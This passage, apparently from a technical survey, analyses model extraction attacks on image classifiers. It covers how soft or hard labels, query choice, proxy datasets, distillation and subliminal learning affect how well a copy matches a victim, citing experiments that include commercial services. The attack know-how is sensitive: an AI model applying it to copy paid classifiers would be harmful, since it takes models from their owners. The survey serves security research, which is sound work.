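Orekondy and colleagues tested the value of full probability vectors using their victim classifier with 256 object classes. They reduced the detail in its outputs in several ways, trained copies on the reduced outputs, and compared these with a copy trained on the full vectors.

| What the victim returns | Accuracy relative to a copy trained on full vectors |
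|---|---|
| Top class only | 0.76–0.84 |
| Top two probabilities | 0.91 |
| Top five probabilities | 0.96 |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |

If a copy trained on full probability vectors reached 75% accuracy, one trained on hard labels would reach only 57% to 63%. This range covers every query budget tested, so extra queries within those budgets did not eliminate the difference.

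Most of the benefit of probability vectors over plain labels comes from a few large probabilities. Rounding to two decimals turns everything below 0.005 into zero, and with 256 classes the average probability is only 0.004. Most classes therefore get a zero in most vectors, yet the copy loses only 1% of its accuracy. The small probabilities might still matter to an attacker who trained on recovered logits.

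Some of the improvement from keeping two classes instead of one could come from giving uncertain answers less weight, rather than from identifying the second class. A hard label has full weight in training however unsure the victim was. In the top-two test, Orekondy and colleagues set the other probabilities to zero without rescaling the remaining two. If those two sum to S, the gradient becomes S·qₖ − pₖ, so an image with a small S counts for less in training. For the gadwall image, S is 0.27.

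Hard labels lowered the copy's accuracy less on a victim with only ten classes. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey, lists results for a CIFAR-10 victim attacked with proxy images. The copy reached 87.32% accuracy with full vectors, 86.91% with rounded vectors and 83.51% with hard labels, which give only the top class. Against the same victim, an attack that makes its queries by perturbing seed images fell from 75.50% with full vectors to 62.55% with hard labels. How much the probabilities help evidently depends on the queries as well as the victim.

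### When soft labels help and when they don't

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, varied the queries systematically. Their attacker has some of the victim's own training images, without labels, and fills up the query budget with other images. The budget equals the size of the victim's training set. For a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.54% accuracy, they report these results:

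| Share of the victim's training images | Other queries | Copy accuracy, hard labels | Copy accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | random pixels | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% | house numbers (SVHN) | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% | random pixels | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Soft labels added almost 21 points when the attacker had very little task data and the other queries were images of nothing recognizable. With real photographs of an unrelated subject the gain was 7 points, and with ten times as much task data it was about 1. When the attacker queried only with the victim's training images, soft labels, hard labels and the true human labels gave nearly the same accuracy. With 30% of the training images, soft labels did not speed up training either. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough task data uses the victim only to label data.

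The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* has no task data, which is the case where soft labels should help most. The finding about in-distribution queries may slightly understate the benefit of soft labels, because a classifier is usually most confident on images it trained on, and its probability vectors for those images are therefore close to hard labels. An attacker with new images of the same kind might benefit more from the probabilities.

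*StolenLoRA* (2025) reports mixed results for soft labels when the attacker queries with synthetic images. The targets are classifiers whose owners adapted a pretrained network by training a small set of added weights. In one of the paper's two settings, replacing soft labels with hard ones lowered the accuracy of a copied bird classifier from 75.35% to 67.00%. In the other, the effect was inconsistent, and hard labels sometimes did better. The paper tentatively suggests that hard labels keep the copy from overfitting to the peculiarities of the synthetic images.

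Wang and Luan also found hard labels doing slightly better, in a medical case study. Their victim classifies images of tissue from PathMNIST, a public medical dataset. The attacker's queries come from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and TissueMNIST, a different medical set. The survey gives two sets of results for this experiment:

| Where in the survey | Copy accuracy, soft labels | Copy accuracy, hard labels |
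|---|---|---|
| Running text | 37.06% | 40.15% |
| Results table | 34.69% | 36.32% |

The table is probably the correct version, because the next stage of the case study starts from a model with 36.32% accuracy. The victim's accuracy was 85.72%, the same figure the survey reports for a model deliberately corrupted with poisoned training data one stage before the attack, so the attack apparently targeted that corrupted model.

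Hard labels did better by 3.1 points according to the text and 1.6 according to the table. Going by the pattern in Shafran and colleagues' results, soft labels should have won clearly here, since the attacker had no PathMNIST images. But the survey reports no repeated runs, and a difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance. Both copies also had less than half of the victim's accuracy, so something other than the type of label was limiting them. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that soft labels always help, but it is too limited to outweigh the larger and more systematic differences in the other studies.

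### Vectors that carry little

A victim can return all K probabilities and still reveal little more than a label. If its logits for three classes are 12, 4 and 2, softmax turns them into about 0.9996, 0.0003 and 0.00005. A service that rounds to two decimals returns this *saturated* vector as 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00. Even with every digit, the cross-entropy loss is almost the same as for a hard label.

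A higher temperature makes more of the difference visible. At a temperature of 4, the same image gets 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. From these rounded numbers, the attacker can calculate logit gaps of about 8.0 and 9.8, close to the true 8 and 10. The attacker could also recover the gaps from saturated probabilities if they weren't rounded.

Orekondy and colleagues say that their adaptive sampler, which is guided by the victim's outputs, did not help against their eye-disease victim because that victim gave confident predictions for all images. The examples in their supplement don't fit this explanation well. For nine ImageNet images, the victim's highest probability ranges from 0.30 to 0.73, and one vector is nearly a three-way tie (0.30, 0.29 and 0.28). The bird victim's probabilities in the same supplement go up to 0.95. The examples may not be typical, but the eye-disease victim is at best an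 uncertain case of saturation.

High confidence doesn't make a vector useless either. Shafran and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 victim model gave its top class more than 90% probability on 59% of random images. At a temperature of 2, that share fell to almost zero. Yet soft labels helped most with random images in their tests. The useful information must have come from the other 41% of answers, from the small probabilities in the confident answers, or from both.

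Such confidence is often a sign of poor *calibration*. A well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. Calibration has no meaning for the dog photograph, because no bird species would be right. The attacker instead needs the differences between the logits to follow real features of the image. If a victim's logits are all twice as large as they should be, it is badly overconfident, but the logits keep the same order and relative gaps.

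*Label smoothing*, in which the owner trains the victim on slightly softened labels, can weaken the differences themselves. With 200 species and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9005 for the correct species and 0.0005 for each of the others, so a sparrow that looks very much like the correct one gets the same target as a gull. The closer the victim comes to meeting these targets, the less its vectors reveal about which birds resemble each other, and reporting more decimals would not recover that information. The effect on its outputs for images of dogs and trucks is harder to predict, because the targets apply only to the victim's training images.

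All of this assumes that the service returns its real probabilities and hasn't deliberately altered them.

### Recovering information from hard labels

If the service returns only the top class, an attacker can try to find the second one by hiding whatever produced the first. This is the main idea of *Black-Box Dissector*. It uses Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which regions of an image raised a model's score for a class. Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the model, so the attacker runs it on the copy:

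1. The attacker queries the victim with proxy images and trains a first copy on the hard labels.
2. For each image, they find the region that the copy relies on for its top class and cover part of it with a rectangle of random pixels.
3. They try several rectangles and keep the version on which the copy gives the victim's original label the lowest probability.
4. They send the victim the covered images on which the copy is most confident, and add the new answers to the transfer set.

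In the hummingbird example, covering the right region might change the victim's label to "common yellowthroat", which supplies the class that the first label left out. If the label stays the same, the copy was probably relying on the wrong region, and training on both versions of the image helps correct this.

A second part of the method deals with overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that a copy trained on hard labels for unrelated images overfitted its transfer set, which is the opposite of the explanation in *StolenLoRA*. To reduce this overfitting without using any queries, they cover random patches of further proxy images, average the copy's own outputs over the patched versions, and use the averages as soft labels for the next copy.

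The test used 30,000 ImageNet queries and randomly selected images. The earlier attack in this table, *Knockoff Nets*, was also restricted to hard labels.

| Victim | Victim accuracy | Copy accuracy, earlier attack | Copy accuracy, *Black-Box Dissector* | Fidelity, *Black-Box Dissector* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% | 82.14% |
| SVHN | 96.45% | 84.50% | 91.57% | 92.33% |
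| Caltech256 | 78.40% | 55.28% | 61.41% | 63.61% |
| Birds | 77.10% | 28.03% | 36.28% | 39.07% |

The gain is 6 to 8 points on every task. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the guided covering lowered accuracy from 80.47% to 76.12%. Covering random regions instead gave 77.11%, so it matters which part of the image the attacker hides. Leaving out the averaged soft labels lowered accuracy less, to 79.02%. Replacing them with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all classes, lowered it further, to 78.22% or 77.46% depending on the amount of smoothing. Soft targets apparently help only if they contain real information about the classes.

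Part of the improvement comes from ordinary protection against overfitting. Doubling the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the full method's accuracy by another 1.2 points. The method also worked on a commercial waste classifier sold through Amazon's marketplace, where its copy was 12.6 and 7.3 points more accurate than copies made by two earlier attacks.

The bird copy is still far below the 68.0% that Orekondy and colleagues reached with soft labels, although they used twice as many queries and the training differed in other ways. Covering images is also an inefficient way to learn second-ranked classes. Each round of the algorithm uses as many queries on covered images as on new ones, and a covered image reveals at most one more class. A service that returns its top two classes includes the second class in every answer.

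## Why answers to unrelated inputs can teach the task

An attacker who sends a bird classifier only photographs of trucks never observes its outputs on birds. The outputs on trucks are useful only to the extent that they constrain the outputs on birds. In the simplest models, the outputs on a few arbitrary inputs determine the outputs on all others.

### Where it works exactly

If a victim applies softmax directly to a linear function of its d inputs, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is linear in the inputs, as it was in the features of the victim with frozen layers. The attacker can again solve for the whole model with d + 1 queries, provided the queries are *affinely independent*. On a line, this means two different points. In a plane, it means three points that don't all lie on one line, and so on for higher dimensions. The queries can come from any source, because the answers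 to them determine the victim's probabilities for all possible inputs.

The queries' location doesn't matter. With d + 1 affinely independent queries, any task input x can be written as a weighted sum of the queries, x = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, with weights that sum to one. The log ratio at x is then the same weighted sum of the log ratios at the queries.

For models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues numerically solved a non-linear system of equations, because the probabilities are not linear in the weights. They used 530 queries, one per unknown, to copy a softmax model with five classes and 105 input features, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Half as many queries gave 99.96% agreement on test data. Taking logarithms of the probabilities first would lower the minimum to 106 queries, if the service returns precise enough probabilities.

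Precision is a serious limit, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the victim computes σ(2x − 1), so its answer changes at x = 0.5, and the task inputs lie between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't know this range and queries x = 5 and x = 6. The victim returns σ(9) ≈ 0.99987661 and σ(11) ≈ 0.99998330. Applying the inverse of σ gives logits of 9 and 11, so the slope is 2 and the intercept is 9 − 2 · 5 = −1, which recovers the victim exactly from two inputs far outside the task.

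If the service rounds its answers, the same calculation gives these results:

| Decimals returned | Slope | Intercept | Where the copy changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Six | 1.98 | −0.89 | 0.45 |
| Five | 1.79 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Two | none | none | unknown |

With five decimals, the copy puts all the task inputs in one class and disagrees with the victim on half of the task range. With two decimals, both answers are 1.00, where the inverse of σ is infinite. Hard labels are no better, because both queries get the same label and the point where the victim's label changes could be anywhere below 5.

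Querying far from the task inputs makes the errors worse. The task input 0.5 equals 5.5 · 5 − 4.5 · 6, so the attacker multiplies any errors in the logits at x = 5 and x = 6 by 5.5 and 4.5. Queries at x = 0 and x = 1 would each have a weight of 0.5, and their answers put the change at 0.50 even when rounded to 0.27 and 0.73.

An attacker who trains a copy with cross-entropy instead of solving equations has a similar problem. A copy that returned σ(9) for every input would again put every task input in one class, even though its average KL divergence on the two queries would be about 0.00004, which looks like near-perfect training.

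### Where it fails

The calculation worked because the same straight line applied to both the queries and the task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate what happens when it doesn't by drawing a victim's decision boundary in a plane whose horizontal axis runs from 0 to 100. The task covers the range from 20 to 80, where the boundary is the line y = αx.

If the same line continues on both sides, α is the only unknown, and Shafran and colleagues count two queries from anywhere as enough. If the boundary instead follows a different line on each side of the task, each new line adds a slope and an intercept, which makes five unknowns and a minimum of six queries. With two lines on each side, there are nine unknowns and the minimum is ten. The victim behaves the same on task inputs in all three cases, but an attacker who doesn't know where the task begins and ends has to use extra queries to learn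 bends that have nothing to do with it.

These counts are schematic because they treat each answer as a point on the boundary, but a real class label shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. They also depend on some queries landing in the task region. If all of them land outside it, and the lines there are unrelated to y = αx, no number of queries will reveal α.

Most convolutional image classifiers use *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible images into an enormous number of regions and computes one linear function of the image in each. A photograph of a truck and one of a sparrow almost certainly lie in different regions. If the linear functions in those regions had nothing in common, training a copy on the classifier's outputs for trucks would not help it classify sparrows.

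### Two general bounds

Learning theorists study a closely related problem called *domain adaptation*, in which a classifier is trained on data from one distribution (the source) and must work on data from another (the target). Here the proxy dataset is the source and the task data are the target.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set H of two-class classifiers, such as all the functions that one architecture can compute. They measure the distance between the distributions with the *HΔH divergence*:

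d = 2 · sup |Pr_proxy[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_task[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

where sup takes the largest value (strictly, the least upper limit) over all pairs h, h′ in H. Half the divergence is therefore the most that the disagreement between two classifiers in H can change from one distribution to the other. If the victim and the copy both belong to H, they are one of these pairs, so

disagreement on task data ≤ disagreement on proxy data + d/2

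For example, if they disagree on 2% of proxy images and d/2 is 0.30, they disagree on at most 32% of task images.

The usual version of this bound has another term, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on the two distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that bringing the two samples closer together may not help when no classifier does well on both. In a copying attack, the victim supplies the labels for both distributions, so the extra term is zero if H contains the victim.

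A different bound needs no assumption about H. Suppose no input is more than r times as common in the task data as in the proxy data. Every input on which the victim and the copy disagree then counts at most r times as much on the task as it did on the proxy dataset, so

disagreement on task data ≤ r · disagreement on proxy data

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) derives the same factor for a classifier's error. If the victim and the copy disagree on 2% of the proxy data and r = 10, they disagree on at most 20% of task inputs.

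Both bounds become useless when the proxy and task data barely overlap. Suppose birds make up 1% of the proxy dataset and look just like the victim's own birds. Then r is 100, and 2% disagreement on the proxy data guarantees nothing, because the copy could disagree with the victim on every bird and still stay within that 2%. If some kind of task image is missing from the proxy dataset, r is infinite. Shafran and colleagues estimate that one in ten million random-pixel queries belongs to the CIFAR-10 task, which would make r at least ten million.

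The HΔH divergence gives no better bound. In the one-dimensional example, a classifier that changes its answer at 0 and another that changes it at 1 give the same top class for every input between 5 and 6, but different top classes for every task input. The divergence therefore has its maximum value of 2, and the bound allows 100% disagreement. The bound depends only on top classes, so it doesn't reflect the information in the probabilities, even though two precise probabilities were enough to recover the victim. An attacker also couldn't estimate the divergence, since that requires samples of the task data.

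A better theorem would still need stronger assumptions about the victim, because two victims could return identical probabilities for every image in the proxy dataset but label birds differently. The attacker would get the same transfer set from both and could not tell which one they had queried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, concludes more generally that a learner with labels only from the source distribution cannot guarantee low error on both such target problems.

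### Shared features and smoothness

Copying with unrelated images must therefore depend on how victims actually behave. A bird classifier uses the same weights to compute features for trucks as for birds, and its log ratios are linear in those features. The argument about weighted sums then applies to the features instead of the pixels. If the features of a hummingbird equal a weighted sum of the features of a green car, a pine branch and a fishing lure, with weights that sum to one, then the classifier's log ratios for the hummingbird are the same weighted sum of its log ratios for the other three images. The proxy images have to vary in every feature that the task uses, but they don't have to show the task's objects.

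Two datasets that look completely different as pixels may overlap in their learned features. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this as a reason learned features help in domain adaptation, since the two domains may be harder to tell apart by those features.

The attacker doesn't see the victim's features, so the copy needs its own features that do a similar job. Pretrained weights supply many of them. Copying also depends on smoothness. Trained networks usually change their outputs gradually from one image to a similar one, and they tend to continue the same trends somewhat beyond their training data. If the victim behaves this way, a copy that matches it on many varied images has a good chance of matching it on others.

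If this explanation is right, a network should be able to learn a class that never occurs in its transfer set, and it should learn more from varied images than from monotonous ones. Researchers have tested both predictions with knowledge distillation, where the teacher corresponds to the victim and the student to the copy.

### Leaving out a digit

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large teacher network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and it made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained without the teacher, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

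They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87% of threes without having trained on one. Most of the errors occurred because the offset of the logit for "3" was too low. Raising it by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes, so the student then recognised 98.6% of threes.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why the student learned the offset for 3 poorly. For the offset of class k, the gradient is the average of qₖ − pₖ over the transfer set. Training therefore adjusts the offset until the student's average probability for a 3 matches the teacher's, which is very low because the set contains no threes. The weights, however, depend on which images make a 3 slightly more or less likely. Hinton and colleagues give the example of one handwritten 2 with a probability of 10⁻⁶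 of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another with the two values reversed. From many such differences, the student can learn what makes an image look like a 3.

In a harsher test, the transfer set contained only sevens and eights, and the student got 47.3% of the test digits wrong. Lowering the offsets for those two classes by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2%, so the student had learned a good deal about the other eight digits, which it never trained on.

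An attacker would find this harder to repeat, because Hinton and colleagues chose the corrections that gave the best results on the test set, which an attacker doesn't have. All ten digits also have similar pen strokes, so even a transfer set of sevens and eights is fairly close to the task.

### Noise, simple shapes and house numbers

In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) distilled teachers using inputs much further from the task: random noise, computer-generated scenes (Clevr, plus Mid-Air in the balanced version) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Every student had a different architecture from its teacher, so the two could not have started from the same full set of weights.

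They also noticed that a teacher often assigns most of an unrelated dataset to a few classes. To correct this, they drew images one at a time and kept each one only if the teacher's top class for it had not yet filled its quota. The table gives the students' accuracy without augmentation (adding randomly altered versions of the images).

| Transfer set | Balanced | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
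|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | 81.62% | 33.49% | 14.38% | 2.09% |
| Random noise | yes | 92.88% | 70.15% | 31.30% | 5.40% |
| Clevr | no | 93.68% | 46.63% | 36.58% | 5.24% |
| Clevr and Mid-Air | yes | 96.14% | 66.44% | 47.18% | 8.79% |
| SVHN | no | 97.78% | 80.93% | 40.46% | 17.56% |
| SVHN and TinyImageNet | yes | 98.75% | 81.56% | 64.90% | 45.23% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | | 99.34% | 90.84% | 83.03% | 79.05% |

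A network trained on a classifier's outputs for random noise can learn to recognize digits, but it learns almost nothing about the 100 object classes of CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the shared-features explanation. Recognizing digits takes only a few simple features, and random pixels may vary enough to activate them, but noise hardly ever activates the features needed to tell a leopard from a tiger.

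Among the balanced sets on CIFAR-10, augmentation helped noise the most, raising accuracy from 31.30% to 67.40%. With the photographs, accuracy rose from 64.90% to 79.19%, close to the teacher's 83.03%. On CIFAR-100, augmentation helped more with the photographs, raising accuracy from 45.23% to 67.18%, compared with 5.40% to 18.20% for balanced noise.

Nayak and colleagues attribute much of the success to balance. Their case is convincing for noise, where the balanced and unbalanced sets come from the same source. It is weaker for the photographs, because they balanced SVHN by adding TinyImageNet, whose animals and vehicles resemble the classes in CIFAR. The rise from 40.46% to 64.90% could come mainly from better images. Balancing would also require an attacker to make extra queries, since the teacher has to classify the rejected images too.

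### A single photograph

If the variety of the inputs matters more than what they show, one sufficiently detailed photograph might be enough to teach the task. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) cut a single picture into many small patches, which they rotated, sheared and recoloured. They then trained a student with random starting weights to match a teacher's probabilities for the patches. When both networks had the same architecture, the student reached 94.14% on CIFAR-10 and 73.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.26% and 78.06% when trained on the teacher's own images.

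The choice of picture made a large difference, as a comparison with a smaller student shows:

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30% | 19.50% |
| Space telescope image | 88.18% | 39.68% |
| Bridge | 92.24% | 57.87% |
| City | 93.13% | 64.85% |
| Animals | 93.28% | 66.12% |

The city picture worked nearly as well as the animals, even though CIFAR-100 includes dozens of animal classes. Crowded pictures helped, and across 23 more pictures, accuracy rose roughly with compressed file size, a crude measure of a picture's detail.

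On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a student trained on patches of the city picture reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for its teacher. A student trained on noise reached 0.1%, the same as guessing. Asano and Saeed also generated the images that most strongly activate particular outputs of an ImageNet student. These included a recognisable panda and a lifeboat, neither of which appears in the city picture.

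They report that patches of this one picture work better than patches of 1,000 ImageNet images, but that comparison involves different teachers. With the same teacher and student, the 1,000 images did better after 50 passes over the data, with 50.9% against 45.6% for the single picture.

In a plot of the CIFAR-10 student's features, the training patches lie close together in the middle and the real test images lie around the outside. Plots of this kind distort distances, but the student seems to be working outside the region where it trained. This resembles the one-dimensional example, in which two queries far from the task determined the slope everywhere. The student is also extremely confident about some real images. Asano and Saeed suggest that it learned many distinguishing features from the patches, and that a real object triggers them all at once.

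The student still learned from hard labels, unlike in the one-dimensional example. When it received only the top class, its accuracy fell from 68.69% to 60.75% on CIFAR-100 and much further on ImageNet, from 69.0% to 43.8%. In the one-dimensional example, both queries lay on the same side of the boundary, so they had the same hard label. Thousands of varied patches get many different top classes, so their labels show at least roughly where the boundaries are.

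Results with different teachers give some indirect support to the argument about bends. A ResNet-50 student reached 66.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher but 55.5% with a ResNet-50 teacher, though ResNet-50 is normally the better ImageNet classifier. The smaller network may behave more simply on unfamiliar images, which would make it easier to extrapolate from. Asano and Saeed didn't test this explanation, and other differences between the teachers could account for the gap.

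An attack using only one photograph would not be cheap, because the attacker would have to pay for the teacher's output on each newly altered patch. In the CIFAR comparisons above, the student made 1,000 passes over the data, all of which would require paid outputs.

### Learning digits from meaningless outputs

In all these experiments, the student trained on the teacher's class probabilities. Alex Cloud and colleagues did without these probabilities in a 2025 paper on *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a teacher's abilities from outputs that seem unrelated to those abilities. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora repeated the digit version of the test with 100 random seeds. Their network has 13 logits, ten for the digits and three that don't correspond to any class.

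1. The teacher and the student start from identical random weights.
2. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits, using only the ten digit logits.
3. The student trains on 60,000 images of random noise to match the probabilities that the teacher's three meaningless logits produce.
4. The researchers test the student's ten digit logits on real digits.

The student was right 55.28% of the time on average, and between 26.31% and 76.04% in individual runs. Guessing would give about 10%.

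Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain the effect by following a single training step. Write g(x) for the features in the last hidden layer, so that the digit logits are W_z g(x) and the meaningless ones W_h g(x). Suppose the teacher takes one step on a digit x, and the student then takes one step to match the teacher's meaningless outputs on a noise image u. The student's digit logits for x change by approximately

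Δz ≈ η₁η₂ · M Mᵀ · (−∇ℓ), where M = W_z K(x, u) W_hᵀ

Here η₁ and η₂ are the sizes of the two steps, and −∇ℓ is the direction of change in the digit logits that reduces the teacher's loss fastest. The matrix K(x, u) measures how much a weight change that alters the features of u also alters the features of x.

The matrix M occurs twice because training the teacher on the digit changed its outputs on the noise, and training the student on the noise changes its outputs on the digit through the same weights in reverse. For any vector v, vᵀM Mᵀv equals the squared length of Mᵀv, which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore cannot increase the digit loss and usually reduces it. If the two networks start from different weights, two different matrices replace M and Mᵀ, and their product can change the digit outputs in any direction. Li and colleagues' experiments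 confirm that the effect requires a shared start.

This derivation covers one step on one example, but Kitkana and Arora took measurements over a whole training run. On 78% of steps, the update that matched the meaningless outputs also pointed towards a lower loss on digits, though the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075. When they removed the small part of each update that pointed towards a lower loss on digits, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the teacher's outputs on noise as well as before.

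That result illustrates the problem with the general bounds. Two students matched the same teacher equally well on noise, but one was 45 points better than the other at reading digits. What the student learned depended on the path training took from the shared starting weights.

The knowledge transferred in this test is mostly in the weight matrices. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the digit experiment while training only the offsets, and the student's accuracy stayed close to chance. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the student learned useful weights for the missing digit but a poor offset.

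Li and colleagues say that noise works better than structured images in the subliminal setting because it activates the network in every direction. Nayak and colleagues, and Asano and Saeed, found that noise usually did worse. The results probably differ because their students had to build useful features from the transfer images, whereas a student that shares its teacher's starting weights only has to shift its features in the same direction as the teacher did.

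An attacker will rarely know a victim's random starting weights, but a public pretrained network can give both models a common start. Similar training data may partly make up for a different start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that a shared start is necessary when training on similar data doesn't produce the relevant internal structures. An attacker who receives real class probabilities also doesn't depend on a shared start in the way the subliminal student does. Nayak and colleagues' digit student had a different architecture from its teacher and reached 81.62% accuracy after training only on unbalanced noise.

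## How the choice of proxy data changes the copy

An attacker can choose any public collection as the proxy dataset, and some choices produce better copies than others. Orekondy and colleagues compared several, using victims that classify everyday objects (Caltech-256), birds, indoor scenes (Indoor-67) and stages of eye disease. For each victim they drew queries at random from four sources:

- the victim's own training images
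- a pool of 2.2 million images, which combines the training images of all four victims with ImageNet and OpenImages
- ImageNet alone
- OpenImages alone, a collection of photographs from Flickr, of which they used about 550,000

The table gives each copy's accuracy, with its relative accuracy in brackets.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy, victim's training images | Copy, pool | Copy, ImageNet | Copy, OpenImages | Class overlap with ImageNet | Class overlap with OpenImages |
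|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05) | 76.6% (0.97) | 75.4% (0.96) | 73.6% (0.93) | 42% | 44% |
| Birds | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92) | 68.3% (0.89) | 68.0% (0.89) | 65.6% (0.86) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99) | 68.3% (0.91) | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) | 15% | 6% |
| Eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93) | 48.9% (0.84) | 47.7% (0.82) | 47.0% (0.81) | 0% | 0% |

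The copies trained on the pool, on ImageNet or on OpenImages used 60,000 queries each. The copies trained on the victim's own images used fewer, because the victims' training sets range from about 6,000 images (birds) to 34,000 (eye disease).

With ImageNet, relative accuracy is highest for the victim with the most class overlap and lowest for the one with none. The four victims also differ in other ways, so overlap may not be the cause.

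One of these is the number of classes. Guessing gets 20% of the eye-disease images right, but less than 2% of the images for any other victim. If we subtract the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing, the ImageNet copies of the other three victims stay at 0.96, 0.89 and 0.89, while the eye-disease copy drops from 0.82 to 0.73.

Some victims are also harder to copy, whichever images are used. Even with the victim's own training images, the bird copy had a relative accuracy of only 0.92. Switching from those images to ImageNet lowered the bird copy's accuracy by 2.3 points and the object copy's by 7.2, although the object victim shares far more classes with ImageNet. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the bird copy got ten times as many queries from ImageNet as from the victim's training set, while the object copy got less than three times as many.

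Comparing ImageNet with OpenImages on one victim at a time keeps the budget and architecture the same. In these comparisons, class overlap does not determine which dataset works better. It would favour OpenImages slightly for objects and ImageNet for birds and indoor scenes, but only the bird result fits. The largest difference is 3.4 points in favour of OpenImages on indoor scenes, where it has less overlap. OpenImages photographs often show a whole scene with several objects, which may suit a victim that classifies rooms.

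Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large, diverse set of images makes a good transfer set. That fits their results, but ImageNet and OpenImages are both enormous collections of everyday photographs, so the comparison doesn't test smaller or narrower sets.

### Full overlap that hardly matters

The pool contains every victim's training images, so it has 100% class overlap with each victim. Yet its copies were at most 1.8 points better than the ImageNet copies, probably because random sampling rarely selects the relevant images. Class overlap doesn't measure how often each class appears. For example, the bird victim's 6,000 training images are about 0.3% of the pool, so 60,000 random queries include only about 160 of them.

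The same problem weakens a more direct test. In their supplement, Orekondy and colleagues varied the pool's overlap with the victim's data from 1% to 100%, once by images and once by classes. Copies trained on random queries performed about equally well at every level of overlap. But the attacker made at most about 20,000 queries, so even full overlap provided only around 55 of the victim's bird photographs. The test shows that a few dozen relevant images make little difference, but it doesn't show what several thousand would do.

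### Classes missing from the proxy dataset

The overlap figures also depend on how one matches the labels. Orekondy and colleagues matched them by hand, and counted a match if two labels had the same meaning or if the proxy label was a type of the victim's class, like "Maltese dog" and "dog". ImageNet's "hummingbird" doesn't count towards the overlap with the bird victim, because it is broader than that victim's classes, which separate three species of hummingbird. "Crib" wouldn't match "nursery", one of the indoor scenes, either, even though a photograph of a crib probably shows a nursery.

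To see how much the copies depended on matching classes, the supplement divides the classes of the object and indoor-scene victims into "seen" and "unseen". A class is seen if it is also a class in the proxy dataset. The copies did better on seen classes, but exceeded "70% performance" on unseen ones for both victims.

That 70% probably means 70% of the victim's accuracy, or about 52%, though this isn't clear. It can hardly be plain accuracy on indoor scenes, because the copies trained on random queries had 66.5% and 69.9% accuracy over all classes, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts.

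The main results give a firmer lower limit on the copy's accuracy on unseen classes. ImageNet contains two of the 200 bird species, and the test set has about the same number of photographs of each species. Even if the copy recognised every photograph of those two species, it must have been right on at least 67.7% of the others to reach 68.0% overall. The same calculation gives lower limits of 57% for the unseen object classes and 61% for the unseen scenes.

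These copies clearly learned classes that the proxy dataset doesn't list, but they learned them partly from related images. ImageNet's categories include goldfinches, juncos, jacamars and at least 13 other kinds of bird. With 1,000 categories of similar size, 60,000 random queries would include around 1,000 photographs of these birds. The bird victim therefore has little class overlap with ImageNet but quite a lot of *semantic* overlap, meaning that many ImageNet images show things closely related to the victim's classes.

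### Variety and size

Orekondy and colleagues copied the commercial face-analysis service using two proxy datasets of faces, to compare the effect of the data's variety with that of its size. CelebA has 220,000 pictures of celebrities, and the other set has 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages photographs. The researchers trained copies with up to 30,000 queries from each set and tested them on images from both.

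Copies trained on the smaller set, the OpenImages faces, did better, reaching 0.82 of the service's accuracy on both test sets. The range across all copies was 0.76 to 0.82. Orekondy and colleagues attribute the smaller set's advantage to the greater diversity of its images. With a fixed query budget, the attacker never sends most of the extra images in a larger proxy dataset, so they help only if they make the sample more varied.

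Correia-Silva and colleagues used a large, varied set of three million photographs. They copied three victims they had trained themselves and Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, a commercial service that recognises facial expressions. The copy of the API reached at least 97.3% of its performance. For their own victims, adding images from the victim's domain raised the lowest result from 93.7% to 98.6%.

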